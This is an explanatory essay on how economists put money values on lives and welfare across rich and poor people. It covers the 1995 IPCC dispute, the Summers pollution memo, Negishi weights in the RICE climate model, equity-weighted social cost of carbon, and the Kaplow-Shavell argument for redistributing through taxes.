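Bids are least reliable when a poor person has the most at stake, such as their life. Governments still need to put a money value on preventing deaths when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air, and economists usually base it on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million, and on average one of them would be saved. Economists call the $1 million the value of a statistical life, because nobody knows in advance whose life will be saved. The example comes from *The Use of Average Damages* (2001) by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments.

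A World Bank report, *The Global Health Cost of PM2.5 Air Pollution*, gives an example with smaller sums. If people would pay an average of $40 to remove a 2.5 in 10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $40 divided by 0.00025, or $160,000. To cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, people in the first example would pay $100 each, and people in this one would pay $16.

The second group may simply be poorer. What a person gains from a small cut in risk is the size of the cut times the utility of staying alive. She will pay that gain divided by her marginal utility of money, so

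*value of a statistical life = utility of staying alive ÷ marginal utility of money.*

The marginal utility of money falls as people get richer, so the money value of a life rises with income even if staying alive is equally good for everybody. If it is equally good and the elasticity of marginal utility, ε, is 1, the money value of a life is 20 times as high for someone with 20 times the income.

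### The dispute of 1995

In 1995 the IPCC was finishing its second assessment, which included a chapter on the damage climate change would do. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the economist David Pearce and his co-authors had valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones.

An invented example shows how much such figures matter. Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones.

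| Value of a life | Total damage from deaths | Poor countries' share of it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $24 billion | 37.5% |
| The average, $240,000, everywhere | $24 billion | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $150 billion | 90% |

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the IPCC economists' procedures "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to ministers around the world before a climate conference in Berlin that spring. The letter appears in a submission by the campaign group GCI. In late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work at a meeting in Geneva. They wanted the same value for every life, preferably the higher one. Some people in rich countries agreed. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, had called the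 calculations "ludicrous".

The critics also feared that governments might conclude from the totals that doing little was cheaper. Aubrey Meyer of GCI pointed out that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of the world's output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent. Meyer also noticed that the economists assumed poor countries would stay poor when they valued future lives there, although other IPCC work assumed that the same countries would grow richer and emit more.

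David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He thought a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked his team for one. He also said that averaging would hardly change the conclusions and that using the higher value everywhere had no scientific basis. Richard Tol, another lead author, told the Indian magazine Down To Earth that the IPCC's task was to review the literature, which was "largely silent".

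Pearce was right about averaging, at least for the total. In the table, averaging moves most of the damage to poor countries but leaves the sum at $24 billion, so it doesn't strengthen the case for cutting emissions. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which governments eventually approved, makes the same point and adds that using rich countries' values everywhere would make the estimated damage several times larger. It also acknowledges that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, but the chapter stayed the same.

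### Worth less money and worth less

The philosopher John Broome blames the dispute on the word "value", which caused similar trouble with the theatre tickets. The economists used it to mean how much money people would pay, but their readers took them to mean that saving an Indian does much less good than saving an American. The economists had described a correction, since weights inversely proportional to income would make the values equal. But they presented it as optional, and justified it by the injustice of the income distribution and by countries' different responsibility for climate change. Broome thinks they missed the main reason, which is that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person.

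The money value of a person's life is the worth of her life divided by the marginal utility of money, which is how much an extra dollar is worth to her. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, and this alone can explain a fifteenfold gap, even if rich and poor lives are worth the same. Anyone who infers from the gap that a poor person's life is worth less has left the marginal utility of money out of the calculation.

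Some economic models also make the second claim, though less dramatically. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* (2024), measure the utility of a year of life from the income at which a person would be indifferent between living and dying, which they set at $1 a day. If ε is 1, a year on $50,000 then brings about 2.6 times as much utility as a year on $2,500. The value of a statistical life is about 51 times as high for the richer person, because a year of her life brings 2.6 times as much utility and an extra dollar brings her one-twentieth as much. The 2.6 depends on the indifference income, which is very hard to observe. If that income were 10 cents a day, the ratio would be 1.7.

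Broome accepts that life probably goes somewhat better in rich countries, where people report being happier. But happiness rises far less than in proportion to income, and he thinks it reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat a year of healthy life as equally good for everyone.

Economists often defend these figures by saying that they put a value on small risks, not on lives. Broome replies that a risk of death is bad only because death is bad. Suppose a threat will kill one person, picked at random from a thousand who are alike in every relevant way. The usual theory of choice under risk implies that removing the threat does exactly as much good as saving one identified person from that group. He allows that fairness may be a reason to treat the two cases differently, but the life saved still has value when it is called "statistical".

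### Paying a poor country to take the pollution

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo suggesting that the Bank encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. Summers (1991) argued in *The Lawrence Summers Memo* that if lost earnings measure the harm from illness and death, pollution does the least harm where wages are lowest, and called this logic "impeccable". He added that the first units of pollution probably do little damage, so thinly populated African countries were "vastly UNDER-polluted", and that demand for a clean environment rises steeply with income. According to a critical column by PCDForum (1992), *The Economist* published the memo under the title "Let them eat pollution".

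Lost earnings are a poor measure because they imply that killing a pensioner costs nothing, and the IPCC considered them a badly founded guide to welfare. But willingness to pay leads to much the same conclusion, and *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers* (Hausman and McPherson, 2010) treats the argument as standard welfare economics.

Suppose an incinerator will cause one death wherever it stands. The residents of a rich town would pay up to $1.5 million to get rid of it, and those of a poor town would accept it for as little as $100,000. If the rich town pays the poor one $500,000, then by their own valuations the rich residents gain $1 million and the poor residents gain $400,000. As long as everyone understands the risk, this is a Pareto improvement, and one can approve of it without giving the rich any extra weight. One can object that only poverty makes the offer attractive, which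 seems true, but a ban would leave the poor residents just as poor and without the $500,000.

If nobody pays the poor town, the move still passes the compensation test with a surplus of $1.4 million. Yet one person dies either way, and the only change is that the victim is poor. Calling this an increase in welfare implies that the poor victim's life was worth less. The memo describes trade in pollution as "welfare enhancing", which is plausible if the residents get the money, but its most notorious sentence, about dumping toxic waste, mentions no payment. Any payment could also go to a government or a landowner while other people breathe the smoke.

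Summers wrote that moral objections to the idea could be turned against every proposal the Bank made for liberalisation. He had a point, because free trade also leaves losers uncompensated, as the repeal of the Corn Laws did. But an economist who worries about uncompensated losers can accept that the objection applies to liberalisation too, and ask about compensation in both cases.

### One value for everyone

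The usual solution is to give every life the same money value. The IPCC reported in 2001 that many analysts considered different values unacceptable in international policy and used an average instead. If the value of a life is proportional to income, using the average has the same effect as applying distributional weights with ε equal to 1. The life of someone with half the average income has half the average value, but their dollars get twice the weight, so the weighted value equals the average.

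Whether this helps poor people depends on who pays for the protection. Suppose a water filter costs $50 and cuts the user's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. It is worth $16 to a poor user, as in the World Bank's example, but $100 at a common value of $1 million. A government that relies on the common value will make her buy the filter and leave her $34 worse off, like the buyers of cheap cars in the previous section. If a rich country pays, she gains $16 worth of safety that she would not otherwise have had. (She would still rather have had $20 in cash.)

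Broome recommends weights that make a healthy year of life equally valuable for everyone, and he would apply them to everything a person gains or loses. In this example, a weight of 6.25 raises the poor user's $16 benefit to $100, as the common value does. But if she pays for the filter, the weight also raises her $50 cost to $312.50, which exceeds the benefit, so the filter fails the test. If someone with a weight of 1 pays, the cost stays at $50 and the filter passes. Both answers are sensible because the weights don't change how she ranks safety, food and rent, whereas a common value for life raises safety above the other two.

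Usually rich and poor share the cost. *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) models a government that chooses how much to clean the air for two equally large groups. In the paper's numerical example, each unit of cleaning is worth $1 to the poor group and $2 to the rich group, and each unit costs more than the last. A poor person's dollar has a weight of 2, and a rich person's has a weight of 0.5. The government can use each group's own value for cleaning or the average of $1.50 for both. The first row below follows from the paper's figures, and the second changes only the share of the cost that the poor group pays.

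| Poor group's share of the cost | Units cleaned, own values | Units cleaned, average value | Poor group's net gain, own values | Poor group's net gain, average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.1 | 5.2 | $2.85 | $3.17 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.0 | $0.96 | $0.75 |

Using the average value leads to cleaner air in both rows, but the poor group benefits only if it pays less than about 27 percent of the cost. It also lowers the weighted total in both rows, even where the poor group gains. The weights already correct for the poor group's lack of money, so using the average value corrects for it twice.

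Ferranna and her co-authors designed their weights for countries at every income level, including poorer ones where data are scarce. They illustrate the weights with four hypothetical policies in a low-income country of 30 million people. Each policy costs $100 million and saves 300 people under 20. The value of a young person's life ranges from $185,100 in the poorest fifth of the population to $1,308,200 in the richest. If ε is 1.5, the weights range from 3.4 for the poorest fifth to 0.2 for the richest.

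| Policy | Whose lives it saves | Who pays | Net benefit in dollars | Net benefit with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 in each fifth | Everyone equally | $67.8 million | −$8.9 million |
| B | 60 in each fifth | In proportion to income | $67.8 million | $51.0 million |
| C | 100 in the poorest fifth, falling to 20 in the richest | Everyone equally | $17.1 million | $9.5 million |
| D | As in C | In proportion to income | $17.1 million | $69.4 million |

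The dollar sum does not depend on who pays, and saving more poor people lowers the scores of C and D. With one average value for every young life, all four policies would tie at $67.8 million. An analyst who used the weights would favour D. They would reject A because the poorest fifth would have to pay $20 million for safety that is worth $11 million to them. If the analyst applied the weights to the average value, they would miss this loss and score A at about $92 million, which is why Ferranna and colleagues tell analysts to work out values for each income group before weighting them.

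The proposed weights don't make lives equal either. A young life in the richest fifth has about seven times the money value of one in the poorest, but a dollar in the poorest fifth has about 19 times the weight, so saving the poorer person counts about 2.7 times as much. This follows from assuming that the money value of a life rises in proportion to income while the weight on a dollar falls faster than that. If ε were 1, the two lives would count the same. The proposal also includes weights that give extra priority to people whose lives go badly. One version gives so much priority to those who would die young that even policy A passes easily, though every version ranks D first.

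### American practice

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long given every American life the same value, whatever the person's income. But in 2023, when it estimated the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, it valued foreign lives in proportion to national income and added up the values without weights. A Swiss death then counted for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi deaths. The agency explained that the figures reflected what people would pay, not the "value" it placed on risks in different countries. This defence is weaker for the EPA than for David Pearce, whose chapter reviewed other people's estimates, because the EPA added the figures into a total meant to guide policy. Ranking policies by that total treats a Swiss life as if it mattered about 20 times as much as a Bangladeshi one.

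The agency used the compensation test to justify the sum, although people in Switzerland were not going to compensate people in Bangladesh. White House guidance issued the same year allowed analysts to weight dollars by income, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

The administration has also moved away from putting a dollar value on these deaths. President Trump's order *Unleashing American Energy*, of January 2025, disbanded the group of agencies that had set a common figure for the harm from carbon dioxide. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar figure on damage from greenhouse gases unless a law plainly required it. In January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped giving a dollar value to the deaths prevented by reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier estimates had suggested more precision than the science allowed.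 The Department of Transportation still uses a single value for every American when it assesses road safety. But a cost-benefit total counts a death without a dollar value as zero, so deaths from air pollution now count for nothing, whether the victims are rich or poor, unless officials consider them separately.

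## Climate models that weight rich regions more

A cost-benefit analyst who adds up dollars weights people's welfare unequally without writing any weights down. Some climate economists do write them down, as numbers in a computer program. The best-known program of this kind is RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced in 1996. The 2010 version divides the world into twelve regions. Production in each region causes carbon dioxide emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later production. A region can cut its emissions, but the cuts cost money and leave its people with less to consume today. The program searches for the cuts that give the highest value of

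*the sum, over all regions and periods, of weight × population × utility of consumption per person.*

It shrinks the utility of later periods by 1.5 percent a year, and it assumes that ε is 1.5.

Suppose people consume $50,000 a year each in a rich region and $2,500 in a poor one. An extra dollar then does about 89 times as much good in the poor region. If every weight were 1 and money could move freely, total welfare would keep rising as money moved from the rich region to the poor one, until everyone consumed the same amount. Yang and Nordhaus reported that with equal weights, capital from the richest region "inundates" the narrow channel they had built into RICE for technology transfers. In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, Stanton (2010) quotes another group of modellers, who admitted that such flows would greatly improve welfare but said that climate change would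 then be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

Negishi weights are set so that moving money between regions does not raise the total welfare a climate model calculates. In the procedure Stanton describes, modellers first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions and note the marginal utility of consumption in each. They then weight each region's utility by the inverse of its marginal utility and run the model again. In the example, the rich region's welfare gets 89 times the weight of the poor region's. With these weights, an extra dollar adds the same amount to the total whichever region receives it.

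The weights also lead to a single carbon price for the whole world. A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of emissions, and a region facing one cuts its emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than the charge. Suppose avoiding another tonne costs $40 in the United States and $10 in India. If a dollar counts the same in both countries, total weighted welfare rises when India avoids one more tonne and the United States one fewer, because the swap saves $30. The total is highest when the last tonne avoided costs the same everywhere, which is the result a single carbon price produces. With equal weights on welfare and no transfers, the same swap would lower the total, because $10 matters more to Indians than $40 does to Americans.

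Nordhaus and Yang wanted to avoid large transfers between regions, which they thought were politically unrealistic. They also wanted a single carbon price, because it achieves any given cut in emissions at the lowest cost in money.

### Weights that change every ten years

Negishi's theorem gives each person one fixed weight, but RICE recalculates the weights for every ten-year period. Fixed weights would not have stopped the transfers, because if a poor region grows faster than a rich one, its marginal utility also falls faster. Weights that balance the two regions at the start would then later favour moving money from the poor region to the rich one.

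As a side effect, recalculating the weights changes how much people in each region appear to value their own future consumption. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* (Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling, 2021) seems to have been the first paper to work this out. Suppose that over fifty years consumption per person doubles in a rich region and quadruples in a poor one, and let ε be 1 for simplicity. Leaving impatience aside, a dollar in fifty years is worth half as much as a dollar today to people in the rich region, and a quarter as much to people in the poor one. A fixed weight doesn't affect these comparisons, because it multiplies the values at both dates by the same number.

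Weights that change every period give the later dollar the same value in both regions. RICE sets this value at an average of the regions' own values, weighted by how much capital each region has. If the rich region has 80 percent of the capital, the average is 0.45. The program then treats people in the poor region as if they cared almost twice as much about their future as they really do, and the highest total requires them to save more than they would choose to. (The paper's abstract has the distortion running the other way, but its introduction agrees with this arithmetic.)

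Anthoff and colleagues also deny that a single carbon price is efficient when countries have different interest rates. Suppose a fast-growing country earns 5 percent on investments because foreign lenders can't easily supply it with capital, and the world carbon price rises from $100 this year to $103 next year. The country could emit one more tonne this year, which saves it $100, and one fewer next year, which costs it $103. If it invested the $100, it would have $105 next year and come out $2 ahead. Total emissions would be the same, and nobody else would lose.

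The swap is a Pareto improvement, so the single price was not Pareto efficient. The argument assumes a fixed limit on total emissions, and it would fail if capital moved freely enough to equalize interest rates across countries, but RICE's regions can't lend to each other. This undermines the defence of Negishi weights as producing an efficient outcome, even for modellers who don't care about inequality.

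### Richer descendants and poorer neighbours

Stanton's main charge is that modellers accept falling marginal utility when they compare generations and suppress it when they compare regions. Economists commonly discount future sums of money at a rate given by

*discount rate = impatience + ε × growth rate of consumption.*

The last term is there because people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will do them less good. With RICE's values and growth of 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4.5 percent, and a dollar of climate damage a century from now counts for about 1.2 cents. Impatience alone would give a rate of 1.5 percent and a value of about 23 cents, so falling marginal utility reduces the value about eighteenfold. But the Negishi weights cancel the same reasoning when the victims are alive today and poorer than we are, and Stanton accuses the modellers of "trying to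 have it both ways".

One remedy Stanton suggests is to add up money instead of utility, which would ignore falling marginal utility in both comparisons. This would be consistent, but on the same figures it would make damage a century away count about eighteen times as much, so it would not suit anyone who wants a low carbon price. Stanton also suggests publishing results with and without the weights. Most people who use the results have never heard of the weights, partly because modellers tend to describe them with phrases such as equalising "the shadow price of capital".

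Nordhaus has replied that the program only simulates a market. In a passage that Simon Lang quotes in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Nordhaus wrote that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". On this view, the weighted total is a way to calculate what competitive markets would do, as it was for Negishi.

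The reply answers the charge of inconsistency well. People in real markets save less when they expect to be richer later, and rich countries don't give most of their income to poor ones, so a model of markets should include both features. But the reply also implies that RICE can't show what the carbon price should be. No existing market has a single carbon price that covers the damage to the whole world. RICE simulates a market in which governments have already adopted such a price, and an economist who recommends it still has to say why she prefers it to the alternatives.

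Joshua Abbott and Eli Fenichel titled a 2014 paper *Following the golden rule: Negishi welfare weights without apology*. Whether the Golden Rule supports Negishi weights depends on how one applies it. If it requires choosing a policy as though one might turn out to be anyone in the world, it favours equal weights, since most people would rather insure against being born poor. If it requires only that we value other people's gains and losses as they do, Kenyans decide how much money a cooler climate is worth to Kenyans, which fits Negishi weights better. But respecting each country's own valuation does not by itself justify adding up the valuations dollar for dollar.

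Another defence is that the weights separate climate change from the much larger problem of world poverty. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, show that this separation doesn't pick out a single efficient outcome, because climate policy has winners and losers of its own. As with the village and the factory, the outcome depends on who holds the right. If countries have a right to pollute, those who benefit from cuts should pay for them. If countries have a right to an unpolluted atmosphere, polluters should pay for the cuts and for the damage that remains. Each rule leads to a different efficient outcome, with its own welfare weights and payments between countries. The Negishi outcome, which Lang and colleagues describe as a mixture of the two kinds of right, has no such payments, so each region pays for its own cuts and bears its own damage. Modellers who choose it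 to avoid taking sides on distribution are therefore still deciding that a flooded country should get no compensation.

### Equal weights without transfers

Stanton wrote that Negishi-weighted policies would be optimal only in a world where global redistribution cannot and will not take place. In a 2016 post for Equitable Growth, DeLong objected that they would not be optimal even then, because a good policy counts its effects on everybody's utility equally even if no money can move between regions.

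In a paper revised in May 2026, Lang asks whether a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally would set a higher carbon price than one who uses Negishi weights. The simplest version of the model has a rich North and a poor South, which face the same carbon price and cannot transfer money to each other. Each region pays for its own emission cuts, and the damage it suffers depends on the two regions' combined cuts.

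At the price that Negishi weights imply, a slight increase would cost the world as much as it saved. Suppose both amounts are $100 million. If the South would bear $30 million of the cost and receive $50 million of the benefit, it would gain $20 million and the North would lose $20 million. The dollar total wouldn't change, but welfare would rise, because a dollar does more good in the South. If the South would bear $50 million of the cost and receive only $30 million of the benefit, equal weights would call for a lower price. Lang's condition for a higher price is

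*South's marginal damage ÷ North's marginal damage > slope of North's abatement cost ÷ slope of South's abatement cost.*

Marginal damage is the harm that one more tonne of emissions does to a region. The slope is how quickly the cost of cutting another tonne rises as the region cuts more. Where that cost rises steeply, a higher carbon price leads to few additional cuts, so the region spends little more on cutting emissions.

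Lang illustrates the size of the effect with an example in which the South has 3.7 times as many people as the North, and the North is 3.2 times as rich per person. The table compares the price under equal weights with the price under Negishi weights when each region's slope is the same relative to the size of its economy.

| Damage to the South, relative to its economy | Change in price if ε is 1 | Change in price if ε is 1.5 |
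|---|---|---|
| Half the North's | −17% | −23% |
| Same as the North's | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the North's | +16% | +22% |

The two prices can also be seen as the results of two ways of voting. Suppose the North would like a world carbon price of $30 and the South one of $60. Suppose also that utility is logarithmic, each tonne does the same damage as the last, and larger economies have proportionally more ways to cut emissions at any given cost. Negishi weights then lead to an average of the two prices weighted by wealth, which is about $46 because the South has 54 percent of the wealth. Equal weights lead approximately to an average weighted by population, which is about $54 because the South has 79 percent of the people. Lang calls the two methods "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote", as Argenziano and Gilboa did for the market. Alan Manne, who helped build a rival model called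 MERGE, had already written in 1999 that a region's Negishi weight could be interpreted as its "dollar voting rights".

Population and income growth also matter, because cuts cost money now and prevent damage later. In a version of the model with two periods fifty years apart, Lang lets the South's population grow by 2 percent a year while the North's stays the same. Equal weights then raise the price by 22 percent if ε is 1, even when damage is the same relative to each economy, because more of the future victims live in the South. Fast income growth in the South can have the opposite effect, because the victims will be less poor. If ε is 1.5, raising the growth of Southern incomes from 2 to 4 percent a year reduces the difference between the two prices from 29 to 16 percent.

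### What happens in RICE

In theory, equal weights could raise or lower the carbon price, so Lang ran RICE with and without them. No run allowed money to move between regions. The table shows total industrial emissions from 2005 to 2595 and prices per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Weights and prices | Carbon price in 2025 | Peak warming | Emissions compared with Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | 3.00°C | |
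| Equal weights, one price | $29 | 2.93°C | 5% lower |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States | 2.60°C | 21% lower |

With a single price, equal weights raise it by about 15 percent. Lowering the rate at which the program discounts future utility has a much larger effect. When Lang cut that rate from 1.5 to 0.1 percent a year, the price under Negishi weights rose from $25 to $100, and equal weights raised it by a further 21 percent.

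Equal weights have a much larger effect when carbon prices can differ by region. Total welfare is then highest when cutting the last tonne of emissions reduces welfare by the same amount in every region, even though the dollar cost differs. Under RICE's assumptions, a dollar adds about 70 times as much welfare in Africa as in the United States, so the American price is nearly 70 times the African one. The European Union's price is $199, China's is $32 and India's is $10. The poorest regions emit more than under Negishi weights, but total emissions are lower because other regions cut more. Rich regions lose overall, although even they consume more after 2150 because the planet is cooler.

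Regional prices are wasteful because an American firm would spend $338 to avoid a tonne of emissions that an African firm could avoid for about $5. If the American firm paid the African one $100 to do it, both would gain, and the climate would be the same. Lang accepts that regional prices are Pareto efficient only if such payments are impossible. That is a strong assumption, since countries already give aid and could trade permits to emit. For a planner who counts everyone equally and can't transfer money between regions, regional prices are better than a single price, but a single price with payments to poor regions would be better still. In an earlier draft, Lang found that spending a transfer on emission cuts in developing countries considerably increased the cuts that were worth making.

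The 15 percent increase in the single price comes almost entirely from Africa. Among the twelve regions, Africa suffers the most damage relative to its economy and has the fastest-growing population. Its abatement costs also rise fairly steeply, so a higher price adds less to what it pays. As the poorest region, it has the smallest Negishi weight, about a seventieth of the American one. When Lang removed Africa from the equally weighted total, peak warming returned to 3.00°C, the same as with Negishi weights. The same happened when Africa stayed in the total but was assumed to suffer only as much from a given rise in temperature as the United States does.

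Lang also calculated which world carbon price in 2025 would be best for each region alone. Africa's is $64 and America's is $30, which fits the idea that Negishi weights give too little weight to the people who most want action. But the European Union's is $63, because its abatement costs rise so steeply that other regions would make most of the additional cuts. India's is $29, China's is $13 and Russia's is $7. So the regions don't divide neatly into rich and poor, and a model with a different estimate of damage in Africa could reverse the result. Lang used only one model, which doesn't represent inequality within its twelve regions.

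Stanton's charge is therefore better supported as a description of the weights than as a prediction about policy. The code weights an American's welfare about 70 times as heavily as an African's. Whether that leads to too little action on climate change depends on who suffers from warming and who pays to prevent it.

### Whose losses count

Governments more often use a simpler figure, the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Before calculating it, they have to decide whose harm to count. *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) compares three answers for the United States.

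| Whose losses count | How dollars count | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | Equally | Roughly a tenth of the worldwide figure |
| Everyone in the world | Equally | $190 |
| Everyone in the world | More for the poor | $400 to over $1,300 |

The EPA adopted the $190 estimate in December 2023. It has the same asymmetry that Stanton found in RICE, although it doesn't use Negishi weights. Future dollars count for less because future people will be richer, but a dollar lost in Bangladesh today counts the same as a dollar lost in Switzerland.

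For the last row, Prest and colleagues multiplied each country's losses by a distributional weight of

*(income in the country ÷ median American income)^−ε.*

The weights use an ε of 1.4, the value that the White House suggested in 2023. A country with a third of American income gets a weight of nearly 5. The typical American is richer than about 90 percent of the world's people, so almost all the weights are above 1. With discounting held the same, the weights raise the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. They raise it four- to tenfold if ε is between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25-fold if ε is 2. The range from $400 to $1,300 comes from the rate of impatience, which is 1.5 percent a year for the low figure and 0.1 percent for the high one.

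As ε rises from zero, the weighted social cost of carbon first falls, because a higher ε gives less weight to damage to richer future generations. It then climbs steeply, once the extra weight on damage in poor countries outweighs this effect.

The $1,300 is measured in dollars to a typical American, and an analyst who used dollars to a typical Indian would get a much smaller number. Prest and colleagues compare this choice to a choice of units, which can't affect the verdict on a policy as long as the analyst weights the costs in the same way. Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* warns that the weights could count against rules that raise the price of electricity, which takes a large share of a poor household's budget. Suppose a rule costs $300 for each tonne it prevents. If typical Americans pay, the rule fails when preventing a tonne is valued at $190 and passes at $1,300. If the whole cost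 falls on households with a quarter of the median income, the same weights raise the $300 to about $2,090, and the rule fails again.

Germany uses weights of this kind in its official figure for climate damage, with German incomes as the reference point, and they raise the figure by roughly as much. In 2025 the American government withdrew its guidance on weights and largely stopped putting a dollar figure on climate damage.

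Counting only American losses gives foreigners' welfare a weight of zero, less than the one-seventieth that RICE gives to Africans. Most of the people left out are poor, and the Climate Impact Lab, a group that estimates climate damage, found that the harm to the United States looks fairly mild compared with the harm to the world. But this method also leaves out rich foreigners such as the Swiss, so it does not favour the rich as such. An official can defend it by saying that a government should serve its own citizens, without taking a view on how much a Bangladeshi's life is worth.

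That defence has a problem even when countries are equally rich. Suppose ten such countries each suffer a tenth of the $190 of harm from every tonne. If each counts only its own losses, it will pay no more than $19 to avoid a tonne. But even counting only its own losses, each would be better off if all ten agreed to pay up to $190.

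## A park for the rich, with the income tax left to help the poor

The regions in RICE can't send each other money, but a government can move money between its own rich and poor citizens through taxes. Many economists think this answers the objection to adding up dollars. *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), by the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, begins with a city considering neighbourhood parks at $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park and residents of a poor one $500,000, though a park would add the same amount to well-being in either place. The efficient choice is to build only in the rich neighbourhood, because only its residents would pay more than a park costs.

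That choice gives rich residents' well-being four times the weight of poor residents', since the same gain counts as $2 million in the rich neighbourhood and $500,000 in the poor one. A park in the poor neighbourhood would have to do more than twice as much good as it does before the city would build it.

An analyst who counted everyone's well-being equally would treat the two parks alike, but whether to build either would depend on who pays. Suppose the neighbourhoods have equal populations, the rich residents have four times the income, and a dollar does four times as much good for a poor resident. The table measures welfare in units of the good a dollar does for a rich resident, so either park brings a gain of $2 million.

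| Who pays the $1 million | Welfare lost by those who pay | Does either park raise total welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| The rich neighbourhood | $1 million | Yes |
| Both, in proportion to income | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Both, equally | $2.5 million | No |
| The poor neighbourhood | $4 million | No |

Because the dollar sum doesn't depend on who pays, it favours the rich neighbourhood's park even if the poor neighbourhood pays the whole cost and loses twice as much welfare as the rich one gains. If each neighbourhood had to pay for its own park, the bids would be a good guide, as they were for the buyers of cheap cars.

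### Build the efficient park and change the taxes

Poor residents would rather have $600,000 in cash than a park, and giving them the cash would save the city $400,000. The best defence of efficiency builds on this. Suppose the city has decided, out of fairness, to put its one park in the poor neighbourhood. An economist proposes building it in the rich neighbourhood instead, raising taxes there by $2 million and giving the poor neighbourhood $500,000. The rich residents would pay exactly what the park is worth to them, and the poor residents would get exactly what it would have been worth to them. Everybody would be as well off as under the city's plan, and the city would have an extra $1.5 million to share out.

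Higher taxes on the rich discourage work, but so does a benefit that goes only to the poor, because people lose it when they earn more. Suppose 10,000 people live in each neighbourhood, so that a park is worth $200 to each rich resident and $50 to each poor one. Under the city's plan, someone who earns enough to move from the poor neighbourhood to the rich one loses a park worth $50. Under the economist's plan, the same person gains a park worth $200, pays $200 more in tax and gives up $50 in cash. The move costs $50 under either plan, so both plans give people the same incentive to work.

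Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general version of this result in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*. In their model, the benefits of a government programme depend on people's incomes, and the government can adjust the income tax to match. It should then choose the programme with the largest net benefit in unweighted dollars. This holds even if the government cares only about the worst-off person, because it can do all the redistributing through the tax.

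On this defence, adding up dollars does not imply that a dollar matters equally to everyone, because it is half of a plan. The other half is a tax change that may be as generous to the poor as anyone likes.

### A legal rule that works like a tax

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends the argument to judges and regulators, who also face choices between helping the poor and avoiding waste. Suppose high earners pay 30 percent in income tax, and a wasteful legal rule transfers another 1 percent of their income to the poor. They keep 69 cents of each additional dollar. If the government replaces the rule with an efficient one and raises the tax to 31 percent, they still keep 69 cents and the poor still get the money, but without the waste the old rule caused.

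Kaplow and Shavell's main example is about accidents. Under an efficient rule, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, and accidents and precautions together cost each person an average of $1,000 a year. Under another rule, courts set higher damages for rich injurers and lower ones for poor injurers, so the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Compared with the efficient rule, someone with no income gains $500 and someone with an income of $100,000 loses $1,000, with a steady change in between. The second rule therefore works like an additional income tax of 1.5 percent. The table first combines this rule with a 20 percent tax on income above $10,000, which includes a payment to people with less than that, and then replaces the rule with a higher tax.

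| | Rule that favours the poor, 20% tax | Efficient rule, 21.5% tax |
|---|---|---|
| No income: accident costs | $500 | $1,000 |
| No income: payment from the government | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $100,000: accident costs | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000: tax | $18,000 | $19,000 |
| Average tax revenue per person | $8,000 | $8,250 |

The person with no income is $1,500 ahead in both columns, and the person with $100,000 pays $20,000 in both. People with incomes in between also come out the same in both, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. But if incomes are spread evenly, the government collects $250 more per person, which is the amount wasted on badly chosen precautions under the first rule. If the government returns the $250, everybody is better off.

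A similar comparison places a luxury tax between a legal rule and an income tax in efficiency. A rule that makes yacht owners take excessive care wastes money on care, discourages yachting and gives the rich less reason to earn. A tax on yachts avoids the wasted care, and an income tax also avoids distorting the choice between yachts and golf. Kaplow and Shavell add that legal rules redistribute poorly because they reach only the few people who end up in lawsuits, and because prices usually adjust to cancel the effect when the parties have a contract.

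### What the argument requires

The argument depends on people noticing what a legal rule costs them as they earn more. If they didn't, a rule that favours the poor would discourage work less than a tax does. Kaplow and Shavell agree that this is an empirical question, but see no reason to think that people would underestimate the cost rather than overestimate it.

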